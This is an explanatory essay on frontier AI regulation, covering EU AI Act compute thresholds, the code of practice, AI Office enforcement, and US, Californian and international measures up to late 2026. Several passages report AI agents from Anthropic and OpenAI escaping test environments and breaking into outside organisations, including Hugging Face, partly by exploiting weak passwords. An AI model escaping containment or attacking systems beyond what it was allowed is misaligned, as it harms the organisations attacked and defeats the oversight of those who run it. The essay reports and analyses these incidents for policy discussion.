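Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold but well under the 10²⁶ in President Biden's order. In the EU, Meta will have to meet all four extra duties for this model once its transition period ends in August 2027, even though it published the parameters. Meta had nothing to report about the model in the United States. Biden's separate rule on computing clusters did not apply either, since Meta used about 16,000 H100 chips and the rule covered only clusters of roughly 100,000 or more.

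Frontier models took almost two years to cross the tenfold gap, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, and by then President Trump had revoked the order. Developers were also supposed to report planned training, so American officials may have heard about some larger models in advance. But the reporting duty had little or no effect on the models that people could use while the order was in force.

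The two thresholds also served different purposes. Biden wanted early warning of models more powerful than any on sale, and asked only for information. The EU's negotiators wanted to cover the best models already on the market and make their developers reduce the risks. An American company could therefore face the heavier European duties for a model its own government had asked nothing about.

### What a compute threshold misses

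In an analysis of the 10²⁵ threshold, the law firm Pinsent Masons discusses how the Chinese developer DeepSeek changed matters. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the computation set as the European threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, yet reported that V3 did better than Llama 3.1 on most tests. Developers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold. The Commission could designate a model like V3 under Annex XIII, but its officials would have to notice the model and make the case themselves.

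Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. A model may solve harder problems if its user connects it to tools or gives it more time to reason. The danger can also depend on a mistake unrelated to the model's size. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations after a misconfigured test environment gave them real internet access. They used fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*.

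The threshold can also catch too many models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes it as a way to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. Llama 3.1 is now far from the frontier but is still above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission has to amend the figure when technical progress makes this necessary, and it had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the official consolidated text.

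### The code of practice of July 2025

Article 55 refers to standard methods of evaluation, but no EU standard for them existed when the duties began. Until one exists, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and more than 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and others took part. The code went through three drafts and missed a May 2025 deadline before coming out on 10 July. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

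A developer that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework for managing risk. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, it decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and how it would recognise a higher level. It then tests the model, compares the results with those limits, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if the risk is too high. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning.

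Signatories also promise to use independent evaluators, unless they can show that the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they cannot find anyone qualified. Negotiators had removed compulsory outside audits from the Act in December 2023, so the experts who drafted the code added a voluntary version. The code is also more specific than the Act about reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

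OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the Commission's first list of signatories either.

Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the law. A developer that has not signed must show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies, and the Commission must assess evidence in whatever form the company chooses. Signing brings a small advantage, because officials must consider a company's commitments under the code when they set a fine.

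The code looks much like the one that France, Germany and Italy had wanted in their joint paper. It is voluntary, much of it concerns documentation, and developers helped to shape the text. Developers also got something like the observation period that the three governments had proposed, since the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on models until August 2026. But the joint paper's code would have replaced most legal duties, and sanctions might never have followed. In 2025 every developer already had legal duties, whether or not it signed the code, and the Act already set the date from which fines would be possible. The code's safety chapter also requires signatories to reduce the risks they find, whereas the joint paper mainly called for developers to describe their models.

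### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, and require a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases the European Commission can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Officials still prefer to start with what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, which they had been holding with developers for a year before these powers took effect. The AI Office differs from the British testing institute and its American counterpart mainly in that it can demand access to models rather than having to ask for it.

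The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the same limit applies to a developer that gives misleading answers or denies officials access to a model. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. Officials must present their preliminary findings and hear the company before they decide, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

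Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single penalty. The article also says that employees and contractors can report their company's breaches anonymously, and that businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but they cannot use it to report breaches of the duties on models.

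### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, a Saturday. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office.

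According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had taken no part in the informal dialogues. Such a request does not prove a breach, since some of the companies may have only older models, for which they have until August 2027 to comply.

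In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew. But the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that it followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices.

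The replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the answers. By then, the Commission had not fined any developer under the rules on models.

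### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The models escaped during the companies' own tests, and the Act exempts research before a model reaches the market. This exemption appears in both the definition of a general-purpose model and the article on the Act's scope (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). If it applies here, the AI Office can supervise a chatbot that millions of people use but not a more dangerous model that its developer has not yet released.

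The Commission can reasonably reply that developers' duties begin before release. Article 55 requires them to reduce risks that come from "development", a word that would otherwise add little. The *General FAQ* also extends the rules to models that a company uses internally, if that use affects the rights of people in the EU, as a break-in at a European organisation might. A developer can hardly rely on the exemption if one of the models was already on sale when it escaped. Bloomberg's sources describe the possible breach as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

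The companies have the simpler argument, though, when a model was never on sale. Article 55 binds only developers of general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of that term excludes models in pre-release research. If the Commission fines a company over such a model, the Court of Justice may have to decide whether Article 55 applies.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments postponed the rules for most high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028. The package also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).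 The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and breaking it can cost up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The duties on models went ahead on schedule. The official text marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and Articles 51, 53 and 101 have no such marks. The AI Office was asking developers about Article 55 within a month of the amendments. By December 2026 the EU was therefore enforcing its rules on models, while its rules for companies that used AI for high-risk purposes did not yet apply. France and Germany had asked for roughly the reverse in 2023.

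### The fears of 2023 against the record

President Macron had warned that Europe would regulate foundation models so strictly that it would stop producing them. So far, little evidence supports this warning. Mistral signed the whole code and is still developing models. Developers that train models with fewer than 10²⁵ operations mainly have to document their work and respect copyright. The first investigations into dangerous incidents concern two American companies. When governments wanted to relieve European business in 2026, they delayed the rules on applications but left those on models unchanged. The rules on models may still have done harm, since nobody can count the companies that investors declined to fund because of them.

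The opposite fear, that the rules would have little effect, is harder to dismiss. A year after the duty to publish training summaries began, more than 30 companies had still not done so. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. Without it, officials would have the legal right to examine a model but might lack the staff to do so properly.

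Still, four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and a company that ignores the AI Office's questions can now be fined. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to explain their safety practices to an authority that does not rely on their voluntary cooperation. The public record does not yet show that any developer has changed a model, or held one back, because of the Act.

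## Which measures other governments copied

Other governments don't have to adopt the EU's rules, although the EU can make American developers answer its questions. Governments that introduced measures similar to those of 2023 rarely named their source, so the main evidence of copying is shared wording and figures, and the order in which the measures appeared. This evidence is imperfect because the same experts often advised several governments, which could also explain the similarities.

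### Testing institutes and their network

Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after Britain. Singapore designated a university research centre as its institute that May, South Korea and Canada launched institutes in November, and India announced one in January 2025. All five used the British name and adopted the basic design of a publicly funded body that studies and tests AI but does not regulate developers. Britain or the United States very likely influenced them, and several use Inspect, the British testing software.

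Whether the United States copied Britain is less clear. Rishi Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, and the Biden administration announced its own six days later, at Sunak's summit. But according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), a British official said the Americans had shared their plans months earlier and had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. American officials could have learned from Britain's taskforce, which had existed since April, or they may have reached the idea independently.

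In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission. In a first joint exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 to learn how to make their results comparable. France joined two months before it created INESIA, so membership may have given it a reason to hurry. Germany had supported the idea in Seoul but was not a founding member and did not yet have an institute.

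The members later dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Signatories of the November 2026 Paris call recognised its role in making test methods and results easier to compare, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). But the network has no authority over its members. In September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute, although the US and Britain had both helped found the network.

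### From company policies to California law

Britain's modestly worded request that companies publish their safety policies remained influential into 2024. Its central idea, that developers set limits on risk in advance, came from outside the British government. Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, and the non-profit now called METR, which tests models, had promoted the approach. Britain included it in its October guide, and 16 companies accepted a version of it in Seoul the following May.

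The EU and California then gave company safety frameworks legal weight. In the EU, developers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice must write one. California went further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time a developer breaks its own framework. Each company still chooses its own limits, so a company with a vague framework is less likely to be penalized.

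The Paris signatories listed the Seoul commitments among the efforts they were building on, but not the Bletchley Declaration or the EU AI Act. Britain can therefore claim some credit for spreading the idea, though California's legislators could also have taken it directly from the companies, most of which are based in their state.

### The compute threshold

President Biden's threshold is the easiest measure to trace. His order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", and California's legislators used the same figure and phrase in their definition of a frontier model. They probably copied the wording from the order, because the mention of integer operations is unusual. Developers do most of their training with floating-point numbers, and the EU's threshold counts only floating-point operations.

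California legislators first proposed the threshold in a February 2024 bill, while Biden's order was still in force. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked three scholars to lead an expert review, which was published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised officials to plan for changing both the figure and what it measures. It mentioned the EU AI Act and Biden's order, since revoked by President Trump, as earlier attempts to govern foundation models, but did not argue for any particular bill. Three months after the report, Newsom signed a law that used the figure from Biden's order.

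The California report also shows how ideas spread through individual experts. It took its definition of artificial general intelligence from the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain had commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, who led that report, also reviewed a draft of California's, helped to write the EU's code of practice and signed the Paris call on behalf of his organisation, LawZero. Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's two lead writers, had also worked on the EU code. Because a few specialists advised many governments, similar rules do not always mean that one government copied another.

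New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, but later amendments brought it closer to California's law. Illinois legislators were considering a bill in 2025 that would have required developers to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly outside audits, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

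South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since January 2026, combines American and European ideas. The government set the threshold for safety duties at 10²⁶ operations, the American figure. The act also has a category of "high-impact" uses that resembles the EU's high-risk uses, and it requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, as the EU does. The penalties are small compared with the cost of training a model. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach can be fined up to 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars, while a training run at the threshold would cost at least 140 million dollars at the chip prices used earlier.

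| Law or order | Training compute | Main duties above the threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, protect the model | Duties apply, and the Commission can impose fines |
| California, 2025 | 10²⁶, with more duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | In force |
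| New York, 2025, amended 2026 | 10²⁶, also with a revenue test | Similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, 2024 | 10²⁶, set by decree with other criteria | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | In force, with a grace period for fines |

Biden's order may have influenced even the EU's threshold. *The U.S. Plans to ‘Lead the Way’ on Global AI Policy*, an article by lawyers on the American website *Lawfare* (Raul and Mushka, 2024), pointed out that the EU's negotiators added their threshold in revisions made after the order. The Spanish presidency circulated a compute threshold of 10²⁶, the same as the American figure, on 28 November 2023, 29 days after the order. The negotiators lowered it tenfold within days. They probably started from the American figure, although the Act does not mention the order. None of the later laws in the table uses the EU's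 lower figure.

Biden's reporting system lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked the order that created it. But Biden's definition is now part of a California law that Trump could not revoke, and several of the largest developers have their headquarters in that state.

### The Hiroshima code

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, G7 leaders published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Japan chaired the group that year and had launched the talks, called the Hiroshima AI Process, in May. The United States, Britain, France and Germany all took part, so no one of them can take sole credit for the code, although Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said he had proposed it.

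The code has 11 points and draws fairly clearly on the eight promises that companies had made to the White House in July. Each promise has a counterpart in the code, from testing before release to marking AI-generated content and working on problems such as climate change. The G7 added policies for managing risk, work on technical standards, and protection for personal data and intellectual property. According to Raul and Mushka, the White House listed its work with Japan on the code among its own international efforts.

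Governments accepted the code readily, partly because it is voluntary. Almost 50 countries and regions joined a supporting group that Japan launched in May 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, opened a public reporting system in February 2025, and about 20 organisations filed reports that spring. Readers can compare the reports, but nobody systematically checks whether they are true. Wang and colleagues had much the same problem when they scored the White House promises.

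Nineteen days after the G7 leaders published their principles, France, Germany and Italy proposed them in a joint paper as a basis for codes of conduct. Signatories of the Paris call cited the G7's Hiroshima process three years later. The G7 code became a common reference for governments that agreed on what developers should do but not on whether to compel them.

### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. A day later, the news site TNW counted 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

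The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and qualified independent evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when models reach certain levels of ability.

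Friedrich Merz signed the call for Germany, but Stanciuc reported that the United States, Britain and France had not signed, nor had China, Japan or India. A few days later, *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), in the French trade publication ChannelNews, confirmed that France had "not yet" signed. It suggested that the French might prefer to initiate a text rather than just sign one, and noted that Andy Burnham wanted to develop standards through the G20.

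The Paris call seven weeks later fits that explanation. The five states that first joined France in signing its text had all signed the September call, which the Paris signatories acknowledged by name. Germany signed the September call but not the Paris one.

Merz's signature is a change from 2023, when Germany wanted codes of conduct for models. The call is still less demanding than the word "mandatory" suggests, because it asks companies to put mandatory testing into their own protocols and does not explain who would enforce it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the signatories created no global testing system and set no technical thresholds. Germany also gave up little by signing, because the EU already requires developers of the most capable models to test them.

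The idea of testing AI before release goes back at least to the Bletchley statement of November 2023, which Germany also supported. The signatories of the later call did not cite that statement. They pointed instead to recent cases in which AI systems had bypassed safeguards and entered real computer systems, so those incidents probably influenced them more than anything Britain had published three years earlier.

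cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, as warning that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws on AI and hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. His point about speed is sound, but existing law may not cover every unreleased model, as the dispute over the AI Act's research exemption shows. Governments can enforce the laws they have while negotiating better ones.

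### The Brussels effect since August 2025

The EU may also influence the rest of the world without persuading any other government. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules can become global because companies apply them everywhere. For this to happen, the EU market must be too valuable to leave, its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, officials must be able to enforce them, and a single version of the product must be cheaper than a separate one for Europe. Other governments may then adopt similar rules, often because companies that already comply want their competitors to bear the same costs.

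Frontier AI only partly meets the last condition. A company is unlikely to spend tens of millions of dollars training a second model just for Europe, so duties that affect training, such as the copyright duty, should have effects worldwide. But after training, a company can easily treat Europe differently by releasing a model there later, switching off a feature for European users, or sending a risk report to the AI Office without publishing it.

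Developers' behaviour since the duties began on 2 August 2025 partly supports the theory. Most of the leading American companies signed the whole code of practice, and anyone can read the training summaries that companies publish for the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew.

It is hard to show that the EU caused much of this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities before the code existed, and its drafters drew on such practices, so the companies also influenced the EU. Since January 2026, California has also required frontier developers to publish safety information and many developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. A company that discloses something worldwide today may be complying with California law, EU law or both.

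The training summary would be the best test of the Brussels effect, because the EU's requirement began five months before California's. But summaries for older models are not due until August 2027, and more than 30 companies had published none a year after the duty began. So far, the EU has affected what some companies write down and disclose. Showing a stronger effect would require finding a safeguard that a developer added because of the Act and kept for customers outside Europe.

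### Rival judgements of who led in 2023

The case that other governments would follow the United States rested on its speed and on the companies under its control. Raul and Mushka argued in February 2024 that Washington had left data privacy to the EU but would not do the same with AI. They predicted that the requirements in Biden's executive order would almost certainly apply before the EU's AI Act. The White House had announced that agencies had met every 90-day deadline. Nover's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* reports that Dev Saxena of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought the order could "spill over globally".

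Both predictions came true to some extent. American developers had to report to their government by January 2024, 18 months before the EU's duties for models began, and other legislators adopted the compute threshold. However, Trump revoked the order 194 days before the EU's duties took effect, so in the interim neither the order nor those duties bound frontier developers. Raul and Mushka were right that the United States would act first, but they gave less weight to how easily a later president could undo the order.

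Supporters of Britain emphasised its agenda and expertise. At the end of the Bletchley summit, Sunak said Britain was ahead of any other country he could think of in developing the capabilities needed to keep people safe, and pointed to the institute's funding. Nover reported that Sunak was praised for getting China to join the declaration. Saxena credited Downing Street with a "great event" but called the American order the most detailed set of AI policies any US administration had produced.

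Britain's AI Safety Institute became a substantial organisation, and other governments copied it. But Britain struggled to keep control of the agenda, as Anand Menon, who directs the research group UK in a Changing Europe, had expected. He told Bloomberg that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit", and he feared a "triumph of style over substance". He thought Britain needed to regulate soon if it wanted to stay ahead, but it still has no law on frontier models. Bloomberg reported that Britain's AI industry had attracted 4.4 billion dollars of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American figure. Britain's smaller industry limited its power over developers, but the government could still hire people to test their models.

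When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, Thierry Breton celebrated the EU as the first continent to set clear rules for AI. He was promoting a law that his own institution, the European Commission, had proposed, and China already had binding rules on public generative AI services. Still, the EU was the only one of the Western contenders to pass a general AI law with duties for model developers. In 2023, however, it had only a provisional agreement and no duties in force, so giving it credit for that year means judging a decision by what came of it later. France and Germany can claim only part of the credit, because they eventually voted for the Act but had tried to remove its binding rules for models.

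Other critics think nobody led, but their reasons conflict. Brent Skorup of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research group in the United States, believed Biden had gone too far and told Nover that many modest-sized and open-source companies would face unexpected scrutiny. This is unlikely for general models, because the reporting threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which few modest-sized companies could pay for. Nover also quotes Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress, who welcomed the order as a start but complained that it did not ban harmful uses of AI in federal law enforcement.

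*With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion article published in Mint in February 2026, makes a broader case against all the major powers. It argues that Washington and Beijing can each use the other's progress as an excuse not to slow down, and that governments keep signing empty statements while people suffer from sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks and harmful chatbots. It calls for middle powers to act together, which Finland and Norway tried to arrange seven months later.

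Critics overstate their case when they say governments ignored present harms. Harris devoted much of her London speech to them, and the EU had been writing rules on biased hiring and credit decisions since 2021. Critics have a stronger case that governments have been slow to put protections into effect. The EU has postponed most of those rules until December 2027, so a job applicant rejected by a faulty program today still cannot rely on them.
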